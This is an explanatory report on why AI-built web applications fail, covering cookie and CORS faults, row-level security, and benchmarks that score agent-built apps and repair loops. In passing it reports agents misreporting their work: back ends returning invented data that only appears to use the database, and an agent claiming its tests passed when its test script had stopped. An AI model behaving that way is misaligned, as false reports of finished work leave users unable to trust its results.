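After sign-in, `express-session` recognizes the user by a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. JavaScript's `fetch` doesn't send or store cookies for another origin unless the code tells it to. Moving the application into containers can therefore break sign-in even when the allowed origin is correct. The sign-in request then returns 200, but the next request returns 401, "Unauthorized".

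If an application uses sign-in cookies and its front end and back end are on different origins, every `fetch` call to the back end, including the one that signs the user in, needs `credentials: 'include'`. The back end's `cors` settings need `credentials: true` and a named origin, because browsers reject the wildcard when a request includes cookies. Other applications keep a token in the page's code and send it in an `Authorization` header. If the model left the header out of one call, only the screen that uses that call fails.

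Access rules inside the database are harder to trace. PostgreSQL's *row-level security* limits which rows each user can see or change. Suppose the agent adds a rule that staff see only their own bookings. If Ada has booked room 4 for ten o'clock, Ben can't see her booking, so the page shows him the room as free. When he tries to book it, PostgreSQL still enforces its rule against double bookings, and he gets a 409.

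Under row-level security, PostgreSQL leaves out rows that a user may not read and raises no error. Checking the database from the administrator's account can mislead, because that account bypasses these rules and sees every row. To reproduce the problem, the query has to run under the account that the back end uses, with the same user details set.

Switching the rule off is a tempting repair, but it can expose private data. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found 1,186 vulnerabilities in deployed applications, including 339 failures to restrict access, mostly in back-end code. A better repair is to let all staff read the hours and rooms but keep the restriction on changes. Authorization problems are common in some models' work, and made up 32.3% of the behavioural failures of Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning in the tests by Tran and colleagues.

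### Passes that the database confirms

A page can also show a success message when the application has stored nothing. *FullStack-Agent* introduced FullStack-Bench (February 2026) to catch this. The benchmark has 101 website descriptions, with 647 front-end tests, 604 back-end tests and 389 database tests.

In a front-end test, a model uses the site in a browser and judges whether the task succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, with half credit for partial success. It then judges whether the database log entries written during the test fit the action, and a success counts only if they do. Without this check, a booking form that showed "Booked" but discarded the data would pass. In a back-end test, a model sends requests directly to the API, and the same database check applies. Database tests examine the tables and a few rows of each.

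The researchers ran six agent systems with the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The figures are percentages, with the unconfirmed score in brackets:

| System | Front end | Back end | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev (the researchers' own) | 64.7 (67.8) | 77.8 (83.4) | 77.9 |
| WebGen-Agent | 56.0 (61.4) | 39.6 (67.2) | 62.0 |
| OpenHands | 40.4 (45.1) | 35.8 (64.9) | 72.5 |
| Qwen-Code | 36.2 (39.9) | 25.8 (59.3) | 68.4 |
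| TDDev | 21.8 (23.3) | 10.8 (41.2) | 28.5 |
| Bolt.diy | 20.3 (22.8) | 12.7 (35.9) | 13.6 |

The check lowers front-end scores by only a few points, probably because many front-end tests involve displaying something and need no stored data. It lowers most back-end scores far more, and Qwen-Code's falls by more than half. Many back ends returned invented data in the right format, although the instructions required every data operation to use the database. In a sample of errors, invented data accounted for 34.3% of back-end failures. Failures to fetch data or submit a form, the closest match to connection defects, made up 19.4% of front-end failures.

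The model is from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the method is still useful for judging an application. After a booking, the user can look for the row in the database, change the name there by hand and reload the page. If the old name still appears, the page is not showing the stored data.

### Controls that do nothing

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) tested newer systems. The benchmark has agents build ten web applications from design files in which people marked 3,253 interactive parts. A program finds each important part in the finished application, operates it and checks for a response. In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the scored applications had at least one control that did nothing.

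Each design has about 325 marked parts on average, so an application can easily fail. The checking program also makes mistakes. Its results matched people's judgments in 88% of the cases compared, so some of the "dead" controls probably worked. The average scores are a better guide to the usual state of an application. Across the 14 systems in the main test, the average was 0.642 out of 1 for placing controls correctly and 0.543 for making them work. GPT-6 Astra had the highest placement score, 0.756, but scored only 0.505 for behaviour.

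The audit does not show how many of the dead controls had a connection defect. The agents' instructions told them to allow the front end's origin and to avoid writing `localhost` into the page's requests. The agents' final messages were not always reliable. For a job-board application, one agent reported that sign-in and the pages had passed, although its test script had stopped because a tool was missing.

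When stronger models make mistakes, the application seems less likely to crash or fail to build. *EvoWeb* (2026) has agents add features to an application over a series of requests. Crashes and build errors made up 2.2% of Claude Fable 5's failed tests, compared with 13.7% to 17.3% for three other Claude models, and a larger share of Fable 5's failures were wrong values or styling. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, often gave each page its own copy of the data, so something added on one page never appeared on another. A broken contract between the front end and the back end would cause the same symptom, but here the browser's network panel would show no request.

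### Websites that could not be recreated

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent with GPT-5.2 rebuild real websites from screenshots so that web agents could practice on them. The coding agent could test its work in a browser, but 39 of the 136 sites still failed.

The most common causes were missing start-up scripts and failures to generate practice tasks. The second is a problem with the researchers' next step and does not show that a website was broken. Among sites that ran but had errors, port conflicts and CORS mistakes caused most of the problems. Many of the port conflicts arose because the researchers ran more than 100 applications on one server, so someone running a single application should expect a failure rate lower than 39 in 136.

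Port conflicts can also cause CORS errors. If port 5173 is taken, for example by a forgotten copy of the application in another terminal window, Vite moves to the next free port. The page's requests then fail when the back end allows only 5173. Chae and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The main remedies work at different points, and none covers every defect:

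| Remedy | In the booking application | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written contract | An OpenAPI file describes `/api/bookings` before the model writes either half | Code that departs from the file |
| Generated client code | A tool writes the page's request functions from that file | Errors in the file |
| Shared schema | Both halves import one definition of a booking | Origins, cookies and access rules |
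| Contract tests | A script sends the page's requests and checks the replies | Origins and cookies, unless it runs in a browser |

The evidence for written contracts comes mostly from teams' own accounts. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a financial company whose teams agreed on OpenAPI files before coding, and whose builds failed if the code didn't match them. The teams reported that their cycle time for API changes fell by 75%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports fewer mismatches in three projects that gave AI tools written contracts, but gives no count.

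An older experiment isolates part of the effect. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, asked models to write requests to services such as Slack and Google Calendar from memory. GPT-4o got 60% right, and 77% when given the correct address and method. The remaining errors were in details such as field names and values, which a full contract would also supply.

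Code generated from an API contract, such as an OpenAPI file, will contain any errors in that contract. *From REST to MCP* (2025) tested a tool that turns OpenAPI files into connectors for AI agents. Its failures came from files that did not match the running service because they had wrong addresses, wrong types or missing sign-in details. An API contract also does not cover the database. In *From Specification to Service* (Chauhan, 2025), agents wrote an OpenAPI file and then a server from it, and most failures came from errors in the database definitions.

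The main evidence for shared schemas is an observation by Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues (2026) in *app.build*. Their system uses tRPC, a TypeScript library that lets a type checker compare the page's calls with the back end's functions. They concluded from reading the logs that this prevented mismatches, but they ran no comparison without it. In the booking application, a shared schema can cause a start-up defect. Docker builds the front end from `client/` alone, so a definition in a neighbouring `shared/` folder would be missing from the image unless someone changes the build settings.

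When Kniazev and colleagues removed the tests of the back end's functions, the share of applications that passed a check on viewing and editing data fell from 90% to 60%, although more applications appeared to work at first glance. The check applied to fewer than 20 of the 30 applications in the full run, so the drop represents only a few applications. Removing the automatic browser tests raised the share of usable applications from 73.3% to 90.0%, because the tests had been rejecting working ones, for example when a button had an unexpected identifier. Limiting browser tests to a few important actions, such as making a booking, may avoid this problem and would still catch CORS faults.

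Contract tests can also be missing without anyone noticing. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a tool that wrote such tests supported only Express, so when it was given an application built on something else, it produced no tests for 64 API routes and reported no error. After the researchers corrected this, the rebuilt application passed all 20 tests visible during the rebuild but failed all 12 that had been held back, because the agent had never built the parts they covered. Half of the 12 failures were missing methods at addresses that already existed, as if the booking application could create a booking but not cancel one. A report that all tests passed is therefore weak evidence until the user has compared the number of tests, and the addresses and methods they cover, with the list of things the application should do.

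## How many generated applications pass a browser test

In a browser test, a person or program follows a written script in the running application and records whether each step produces the expected result. The script covers only what a user can see, so it works for any application built from the same description. According to Krishnan, Vals AI first wanted to use unit tests, small programs that call parts of the code directly, for its benchmark Vibe Code Bench. But unit tests require knowing the application's structure and addresses in advance. Prescribing these to the models would have made the requests unlike those real users write, so Vals AI chose browser tests.

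### Scoring one application under different rules

A *workflow* is one task that a user would carry out, and a *substep* is a single action or check within it. A workflow for the room-booking application could look like this:

```
Two people want the same room
 1. Sign in as Ada and open the booking form.
 2. Choose room 4, 14 December, ten o'clock.
 3. Press "Book" and check that a confirmation appears.
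 4. Reload the page and check that Ada's booking is still there.
 5. Sign out.
 6. Sign in as Ben and open the booking form.
 7. Choose room 4, 14 December, ten o'clock.
 8. Press "Book" and check that the application refuses.
 9. Choose eleven o'clock instead and press "Book".
10. Check that a confirmation appears.
11. Check that the day's list shows Ada at ten and Ben at eleven.
```

For Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues passed a workflow if at least 90% of its substeps succeeded. If the agent left the rule against double bookings out of `schema.sql`, substep 8 would fail. Substep 11 would still succeed, because its list would show the two bookings that the script asks for, along with an extra one. Ten of the 11 substeps (90.9%) would succeed, so the workflow would pass even though the application failed the one check that the workflow was written for.

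Suppose the full test has five workflows:

| Workflow | Substeps passed | Share | 90% rule | Every substep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a room | 10 of 10 | 100% | Pass | Pass |
| Two people want the same room | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | Pass | Fail |
| Cancel a booking | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | Fail | Fail |
| Sign in and out | 6 of 6 | 100% | Pass | Pass |
| Read the day's list | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | Pass | Fail |
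| Application's score | 44 of 47 | 93.6% | 80% | 40% |

The same application scores 94%, 80% or 40%, depending on the scoring rule. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) uses an even stricter rule, accepting an application only if every core task meets all its mandatory criteria, so this application would presumably fail.

The 90% rule and the every-substep rule differ only for workflows with ten or more substeps, because one failure in nine lowers the share to 88.9%. Workflows in Vibe Code Bench have 10.5 substeps on average, so many can pass with one failed substep. Tran and colleagues wanted to tolerate minor errors, and Krishnan adds that Vals AI chose 90% because of how often human testers agreed. The allowance was therefore partly for mistakes by the tester. Someone deciding whether to use an application has little reason to make that allowance, because they can repeat a doubtful step by hand.

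### Vibe Code Bench in March 2026

The benchmark has 100 descriptions of applications, with 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps. The published scores come from 50 of the descriptions. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and workflows from ideas such as popular consumer products and common company tools, and two product managers edited each one. *ViBench*, a similar benchmark with contributors from Replit, takes its tasks from records of real use, which may be closer to what people ask for.

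Sixteen models each built those 50 applications in a container with a terminal and a browser, with up to five hours per application. A program then started each application with Docker Compose and gave it three minutes to respond. If it responded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through the workflows in a browser, using a new session and separate accounts for each workflow. A model's score is the average of its 50 application scores.

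The models had more help than most users would give them. The prompt specified React and Vite for the front end and Supabase, a service that combines PostgreSQL with sign-in and file storage, for most of the rest. It also gave the advice on environment variables and Docker described earlier. Krishnan reports that Vals AI kept revising the prompt until all the leading models could build a small trial application that used every service. An application built from a one-paragraph request, with the model choosing its own tools, could easily do worse.

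GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score, 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%. The worst was Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning with 1.2%. Many applications scored nothing at all:

| Share of applications | Five best models | Five worst models |
|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | 12.8% | 73.2% |
| Never started | None | 14.0% |
| Started but failed every workflow | 12.8% | 59.2% |

The last row is the difference between the other two. Even for the worst models, most of the applications that scored zero did start, so a clean-environment test like the one by Vangala and colleagues would have counted many of them as successes. A likely reason for the zero scores is that an application's workflows depend on the same few functions. All ten sample workflows that Tran and colleagues published for Zeeter, a small social network, begin with signing up, so if sign-up is broken, the later steps can't work either.

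Only 8.8% of applications from the five best models passed every workflow. GPT-5.2 averaged 53.5%, but of its 50 applications, six passed every workflow and nine scored zero. A model's average score is therefore a poor predictor of any one application's score.

Company tools, such as a meeting-room system for an office, were harder than applications for one person, such as a habit tracker. Company tools often have several roles with different permissions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 76.9% on personal applications and 49.4% on company tools.

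### What failed in the applications that started

Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows of applications that had started into six categories:

| Category | Share | Example in the booking application |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | There is no way to cancel a booking |
| Authorization issue | 20.4% | Sign-up does not work, or a manager can't get the manager's role |
| Validation or policy block | 14.8% | The application refuses a booking that it should allow |
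| Other | 10.2% | |
| Display or navigation | 6.0% | No link leads to the day's list |
| Data consistency and back-end logic | 1.9% | The database stores the wrong date |

Policy blocks most often came from a badly configured row-level security rule, the kind of fault that hid Ada's booking from Ben in the previous section. The types of failure also varied by model. Authorization issues made up 30.3% of GPT-5.2-Codex's failures, and missing features made up 58.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

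Missing features are the largest group of failures, and a user can address them without technical knowledge by checking the application against each line of the original request and asking for any feature that is absent. Some features counted as missing may exist in the code, but the tester could not reach them.

The 1.9% for data and back-end logic is probably too low. The tester saw only the page, so it could miss the kind of invented or unsaved data that the database checks in *FullStack-Agent* caught.

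Applications that depend on outside services did much worse. Of the 50 applications, 13 had to send e-mail, take payments through the payment service Stripe, or do both:

| Services needed | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 71.3% | 34.2% |
| E-mail only | 4 | 55.0% | 23.2% |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| Both | 7 | 29.6% | 13.5% |

The payments row covers only two applications, too few to support much of a conclusion, and applications that need both services may also be more complicated in other ways. But the drop from the first row to the last is large, even though the services were ready to use and the prompt listed the steps of a Stripe payment in order. The prompt also forbade fake payments. Without that instruction, a model might deliver a payment page that always reports success. If the booking application sends confirmations,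 its workflows should include checking a test mailbox for the message.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

By 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's leaderboard with 83.52%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.88% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.23%. Subtracting the 61.8% from March suggests a gain of about 22 points, but Vals AI has changed the grading since then. Version 1.1.1, released on 23 November, kept the tasks and made these changes:

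| Change | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| A workflow passes only if every substep succeeds | Lower |
| Another model, the second judge, reviews each failed check, and the failure counts only if the screenshots and other records support it | Higher |
| Vals AI fixed or removed steps that were impossible or ambiguous | Mostly higher |
| A newer model and a newer program operate the browser | Unclear |

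Vals AI applied the new grading to applications that models had already built and reports that all scores fell, so the stricter pass rule outweighed the other changes. GPT-5.3-Codex's March applications would probably have scored below 61.8% under the new grading, so the real improvement since March is probably larger than 22 points.

The size of the gain is still uncertain because scores for the same model varied even before the change. Tran and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 51.5%, while Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) gives it 56.2%. The same page has two scores for Claude Sonnet 5 under the old grading, 86.90% in the June announcement and 81.33% in the results table. The lower score ranked 33rd of 129 but would rank second under version 1.1.1, so scores from before and after 23 November should not appear in one ranking.

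Cheaper models have improved even more. MiniMax M2.5 scored 14.9% in March, and its successor MiniMax-M4 scored 76.4% in December under the stricter rule. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.6% at $0.58 per task, while GPT-5.3-Codex had cost $11.91. Scores still vary widely, with GLM 5.3 Flash at 19.4% and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 3.0%, so knowing that a recent model built an application is not enough to judge it.

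An average of 83.52% could mean that about 42 of the 50 applications passed every workflow and the other eight passed none, or that nearly all of them failed about one workflow in six. Vals AI says that no model consistently produces applications that pass every test. Even with the leading model, a user should expect either some faults in a typical application or serious faults in an occasional one, and can only find out which by testing.

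### Adding features to an application

Users usually ask for changes after the first version. In *EvoWeb* (October 2026), 14 models each built 32 applications, then extended each one through nine further requests without seeing any test results. After each of these requests, a browser agent ran five tests. Three covered the new feature, one checked that it worked together with an earlier feature, and one repeated a test from an earlier request.

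The shares of build and runtime errors given earlier are easier to judge beside the number of tests that each model failed:

| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 8.4% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Build or runtime errors, share of failed tests | 2.2% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 13.7% |
| Build or runtime errors, share of all tests | 0.2% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4.5% |

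The last row is the product of the other two. Haiku 4.5 has the most such errors as a share of all tests. They make up a smaller share of its failures than of Opus 4.8's and Sonnet 4.6's only because it fails so many tests for other reasons.

Most of Fable 5's failures were missing data or controls (23.6%), wrong values (21.3%) and styling that differed from the request (18.3%), which are mostly silent defects. However, the applications in *EvoWeb* run entirely in the browser, with no sign-in or outside services, so most of the start-up and connection defects described earlier could not occur. The 2.2% is therefore weak evidence about applications with a database.

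Adding a feature can also break an old one. Across all the models, 5.2% of the tests that had passed earlier no longer passed fully when the browser agent repeated them. Inconsistent grading may explain part of this, but it is still a good reason to keep the workflows and rerun them all after each change. Every model in that comparison scored lowest on tests of two features working together, so it is worth including a few workflows that combine features.

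Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Fable 5 scored 0.897 out of 1 when the researchers averaged all ten requests, but 0.208 when they gave no credit for anything after the first imperfect request. Their main measure falls between these and represents users with different amounts of patience. It multiplies each request's score by the lowest score of any earlier request, then averages the results. An application that is half right at the first request and perfect afterwards scores 0.50, while one that is perfect until it is half right at the tenth scores 0.95. A plain average would give both 0.95.

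### How reliable the testers are

Tran and colleagues compared human and model testers on 1,401 substeps across 18 applications. For each application, two of three human reviewers tested it by hand from a written script and marked each substep as a pass or a fail, without knowing which model had built it. Agreement was good but not complete, with pairs of reviewers agreeing on 88.6% to 93.6% of the substeps they shared.

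Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded the March results, agreed with the reviewers on 86.4% of substeps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.7%. GPT-5.2 agreed on 36.1%, which is worse than random guessing, so it must have erred in a consistent direction. It may have marked working steps as failures, for example by giving up early, since its tests cost $0.09 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 was the third-best builder in March, so a model that writes good applications is not necessarily good at testing them.

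Human testers make mistakes too. Krishnan describes cases in which a person marked a feature as broken, but the browser agent kept looking and found that it worked.

If its errors were independent, a tester that agrees with a person on 86% of substeps would match that person on all ten substeps of a workflow only 22% of the time. Errors cluster because one missed button spoils the steps after it, so the true figure is higher. But under the every-substep rule, one wrongly failed substep still fails the whole workflow. *WebCraftBench* (2026) notes that a failed check can come from a defect in the application or from a failure of the testing agent.

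The second judge in version 1.1.1 deals with wrongly failed checks but does not review passes. An audit in *EvoWeb* suggests that wrong passes matter at least as much. Engineers scored 300 browser tests from the agent's screenshots and recorded actions, without seeing its verdict, and opened the application when those were unclear. The agent had marked 57 tests as failed, and the engineers gave 9 of these at least partial credit. It had given 221 tests a full pass, and the engineers scored 17 of these lower.

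Rankings are more dependable than scores. When *EvoWeb* replaced the model that graded the tests, the average score of eight models fell from 0.579 to as low as 0.457, but at most three of the 28 pairs of models changed order. Small gaps between scores mean little in either benchmark. In March, the standard error of the leading models' scores was four to five points, larger than the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

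Tran and colleagues also had three models build six applications five times each, and separately graded one set of finished applications five times. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the repeated gradings of the finished set were close together and averaged 37.6%, while the fresh builds averaged 19.4%. The finished set was a lucky one, and the model's work varied more than the grading. Someone who chooses a model after seeing a good demonstration may therefore get a very different result when it builds the application again from the same request.

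For a single application, a person with a script is still a good tester. A browser agent is a reasonable substitute if someone repeats its failed steps by hand and checks a few of its passes in the database. The script should come from the original request, before anyone opens the application, because a tester who works from the page can easily miss absent features. Agents are less reliable when they have to write the script themselves. *WebTestBench* (2026) had agents test web applications without workflows written by people, and they fell well short of what professional use would require. The benchmark leaves out games and complicated applications with live interaction between several users, because current agents cannot follow fast changes on the screen. If bookings should appear on a colleague's page as soon as someone makes them, two people at two computers can test this better than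 an agent.

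## How much repair the applications need

Browser tests count the faults in a finished application but don't measure the work of removing them. Four measures describe that work. *First-run success* is the share of applications that run with nothing added or changed. The second measure is the number of *repair rounds*. *Human minutes* are the time a person spends testing, diagnosing and reporting. *Defects left at the end* are the faults that remain when the work stops.

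If repairs take few rounds or little time, the code may be good or the user may have done little testing. Suppose a user of the room-booking application pastes the errors for the undeclared `pg` and the missing `DATABASE_URL` to the agent, sees "Booked" on the page and stops after two rounds and five minutes. If `schema.sql` lacks the rule against double bookings, the application still has that defect. A more careful user who tests with two accounts needs a third round and perhaps half an hour, but ends up with a better application.

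### Counting manual corrections in 2023

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) includes an early attempt to measure repair. It describes a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer, and reports the system's "human revision cost", the number of times a person had to correct the code by hand. Typical corrections fixed package import errors, wrong class names and incomplete file paths, and each took up to three lines. The count covered seven tasks from a collection of small programs such as mini-games and data charts.

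The engineer agent ran its own tests and retried up to three times, so the manual corrections were in addition to its own repairs. Hong and colleagues also report that MetaGPT completed 100% of its tasks, but they counted corrections separately, so a "completed" program may not have run as delivered.

The measure leaves out the time it takes to find the faulty line, which is the hard part for someone who can't read code. It also dates from when people edited the code themselves. With a coding agent, the person usually passes on an error message and the agent makes the edit, so later researchers count messages instead of corrections.

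### A thousand runs with up to ten repair rounds

Vangala and Malik gave 50 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini in four languages, for a total of 600 runs. They repeated Claude Code's tasks in another 400 runs to see how much its work varied. The tasks included a CSV analyser, a file encryption tool and a server for static files. Each program ran in a clean environment. If it failed, the agent received the error and could try again, up to ten times, with the whole conversation still available.

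People carried out the whole procedure by hand, sending every prompt, moving the files into the container and copying each error word for word into the conversation. They did not use a script because the failures were too varied for one to handle reliably. These rounds therefore count as human debugging, although nobody had to interpret the errors.

| Ran at first attempt → ran after repair | JavaScript | Python | C++ | Java |
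|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96% → 100% | 86% → 100% | 36% → 100% | 18% → 100% |
| Codex | 88% → 100% | 88% → 100% | 44% → 94% | between 44% and 88% → 100% |
| Gemini | 84% → 100% | 32% → 100% | 80% → 98% | about 50% → 96% |

Most repairs took one to three rounds. Repairs that took four or more were rare and occurred almost only in C++. All three agents look nearly perfect if judged only by the final result, but the number of rounds they needed differed by up to a factor of five.

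The first-attempt figures are much lower than those in the 300-project study by Vangala and colleagues, where Claude Code got 80% of its Java projects to run and Gemini got all 40 of its Python projects to run. Newer agents are unlikely to have become so much worse, and the tasks, test machines and prompts were different. The newer prompt told the agent to pin every package, including transitive dependencies, to an exact version, and one version number that does not exist is enough to stop an installation. First-run success depends on the prompt and the test machine as well as the agent, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

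Claude Code's 32 C++ failures show why an error message is often enough for a repair. In 28 of them, the agent had assumed that the operating system already included some library. The agent repaired all 28 once it received an error message containing the library's name. A web application has the same kind of fault when the PostgreSQL server or C++ compiler it needs is missing.

The results provide little evidence about the later steps of getting a web application to work. Vangala and Malik chose self-contained tasks that needed no outside services, keys or credentials, so most of the start-up and connection defects in the booking application could not occur. They counted a program as a success if it ran without an error, so a successful program could still have silent defects.

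### What repair does to the package list

The same study replaces the claimed, working and runtime layers of the 300-project study with three others. The *declared* layer is the agent's first manifest. The *installed* layer is everything the package manager puts in the container from the final manifest, after all repairs. The *loaded* layer contains the packages whose files the program opens while it runs, which the researchers recorded with a tracing tool.

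JavaScript programs never loaded about 49% of the packages they declared, and their manifests omitted about 62% of the packages they loaded. The 62% is less serious than it sounds, because many of the omitted packages must be transitive dependencies, which count as omissions only because the prompt asked for them. The 49% may also be too high, since a package that loads only in some situations looks unused if the traced run did not include those situations.

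Comparing the declared and installed layers is meant to show what repair adds, but the installed layer also includes everything the installer fetched by itself. JavaScript projects had the largest growth between the two layers, but most of them ran at the first attempt and needed no repair, so most of their growth probably came from the installer.

A user can separate the two effects by looking at the manifest alone. If the project is in Git, a tool that records successive versions of the files, this command shows what has changed since the last recorded version:

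```
git diff -- server/package.json
```

A repair for a missing `express-session` package should add one line. If it also changes the versions of `express` and `pg`, the user could reasonably ask why.

Starting again from the same prompt is not a substitute for repair, because the new version of the application needs its packages checked from the beginning. Claude Code did every task three times, and it never declared the same packages all three times for any task in any language. In JavaScript, two runs shared on average only 7% of their combined packages. The agent also added outside packages to about 92% of the tasks that the language's own library could handle, so asking it to do without a troublesome package can be a reasonable repair.

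### Browser tests that guide the repairs

Some defects produce no error message to guide their repair. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested TDDev, a system that lets agents repair such defects. It automates *test-driven development*, in which a programmer first writes a test for a feature, then changes the code until the test passes.

1. A model turns the description into tests, each with browser steps and an expected result, and the user reviews them.
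2. The coding agent writes the application. TDDev starts it, and a testing model carries out the steps in a browser and gives a verdict of pass, partial or fail.
3. TDDev turns each failure into a report, which the coding agent uses to make a repair.

For the booking application, a report could look like this:

```
Feature: cancel a booking
Steps completed: signed in as Ada; opened the day's list
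Failed at: cancelling the ten o'clock booking
Observation: the booking is in the list, but there is no control to cancel it
```

People can write reports in this form themselves. It tells the agent much more than "cancelling doesn't work".

The researchers compared three ways of ordering the work:

| Order | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | The agent builds one feature at a time. After each attempt, TDDev runs the new test and all the tests that passed earlier. | The agent gives up on a feature after five failed attempts |
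| Whole-project | The agent writes the whole application, then repairs all the failures together, for up to five rounds. | A repair to shared code breaks a feature that worked |
| Agentic | The agent has the tools to start and test the application and decides when to use them. | Nothing makes the agent repeat the old tests |

They used 20 applications from WebGen-Bench, a collection of website descriptions with tests that people had written or checked. The comparison group had the same agent and the same tests to read, but no testing tools or repair loop. The scores are percentages, with half credit for a partial pass:

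| Coding agent and model | No loop | Incremental | Whole-project | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Minimal agent, MiniMax-M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax-M3 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Minimal agent, Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Minimal agent, Qwen3.5, with Sonnet 4.6 as tester | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

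With Sonnet 4.6, the gains ranged from 15.5 to 23.7 points. Whole-project repair used the fewest extra tokens, about 1.5 million per application, compared with 4 million for the agentic order.

Qwen3.5 improved little or got worse because it was a poor tester. It often gave the browser a faulty instruction and then reported a bug in the application, and one such mistake used up all five rounds. In the incremental order, 47.6% of the features that had passed later failed a repeated test. With Sonnet 4.6 as tester, the share fell to 14.7%. The Qwen3.5 results suggest that false alarms can do harm, since unnecessary repairs can damage working code. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe false alarms as safe because they only cause an unnecessary repair.

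Regressions also occurred with better testers. In the whole-project order, the score fell from one round to the next at least once in 7 of 20 applications with Sonnet 4.6 and in 14 of 20 with MiniMax-M3. MiniMax-M3's average score was highest after the third round and then declined. It makes sense to save a version after every round and keep the best one, which may not be the last. The researchers give no such counts for the agentic order, but every agentic session ran the tests, on average 7.3 times with Sonnet 4.6.

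The repairs were guided by the same human-written tests that produced the final scores, only in a different format. The gains therefore show that agents can repair listed failures, but features without a test may be no better than before, or missing altogether, as in *Rebuild Dossier*. When a model wrote the tests from the description, they covered 88.9% of the human-written ones. They often missed details such as a confirmation message or a change that should survive a reload, so a user reviewing the model's tests should look for those first.

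The evidence on human effort comes from three professional developers, who each built an application with Bolt.diy, an open-source website builder, once with TDDev and once without it. Without TDDev, they stepped in three times on average and spent 4.7 minutes of a 15.2-minute session on manual work. With it, sessions took 18.7 minutes and they did no manual work after the start, though they had spent time reviewing the tests beforehand. The developers decided for themselves when an application was good enough, so the comparison doesn't show which method left fewer defects.

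### Self-testing and scores in Vibe Code Bench

Some agents test their work in a browser without a system like TDDev. Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between browser use and scores, which did not change when they allowed for how long each model worked. The number of file edits had almost no correlation with scores (0.09).

GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while the related model GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to self-testing.

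The data can't establish that. Stronger models may test more. Or the influence could run the other way, since a model whose application starts has pages to click through, while one stuck on a build error does not. Three of the lower-scoring models (GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) could use the browser but had no usable way to see the page. The sample is also small. Even if the 16 models were independent of one another, which is unlikely because several come from the same company, a correlation of 0.72 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.90.

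Mehta's comparison is a better test because it kept the model the same, and the browser tool made little difference to the functional score. TDDev raised scores, but it supplied a list of expected results, a report on each failure and, in two of its three orders, an outside program that forced the repairs. These results suggest that access to a browser matters less than knowing what to check and acting on the result.

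### Errors fixed before the code is saved

Agents also repair errors that no user sees. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studies the complete record of a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude models wrote over several weeks. The record has 678 user instructions and 210 *commits*, the versions that Git saves. Researchers usually study commits, but errors that the agent fixes before committing do not appear in them.

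Leith searched the session transcripts for sequences in which a test failed, an edit followed, and the same test then passed. In some of these, the agent had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. A model separated these from the real errors, and a person checked every case the model labelled as an error.

| Result | Code-writing events |
|---|---|
| No failure | 90 |
| Error in the test | 8 |
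| Error in the code | 4 |
| Correct change not carried through to the existing tests | 3 |

Errors therefore appeared in 15 of 105 events (14.3%), but only four of them were in the program itself. A failed test in a transcript doesn't necessarily mean that the application was wrong. The count excludes errors that the tests missed. It also comes from one user's project, which had no web page or database, so the rate for web applications could be very different.

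Leith also checked the factual claims in Claude's replies. Claims about the cause of a bug were accurate 89.3% of the time, and claims made while proposing a design fix were accurate 79.4% of the time. Repairs therefore need testing even when the agent explains them confidently.

### How people report failures

Many people still report errors to the agent themselves. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools with a chat inside the code editor. A model classified 24.0% of the messages as reports of a failure and only 5.9% as requests for something new.

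| Kind of report | Share of all messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a symptom | 14.8% | "table doesn't update until I refresh" |
| Pasted error output | 8.8% | A crash message from the terminal |
| Statement that an earlier fix failed | 3.8% | "still stuck" |

In about one failure report in six, the user said that an earlier fix had not worked. The share of fixes that failed is probably higher, because many people paste the next error without saying that the last fix failed. About a fifth of sessions with at least four messages were mainly debugging.

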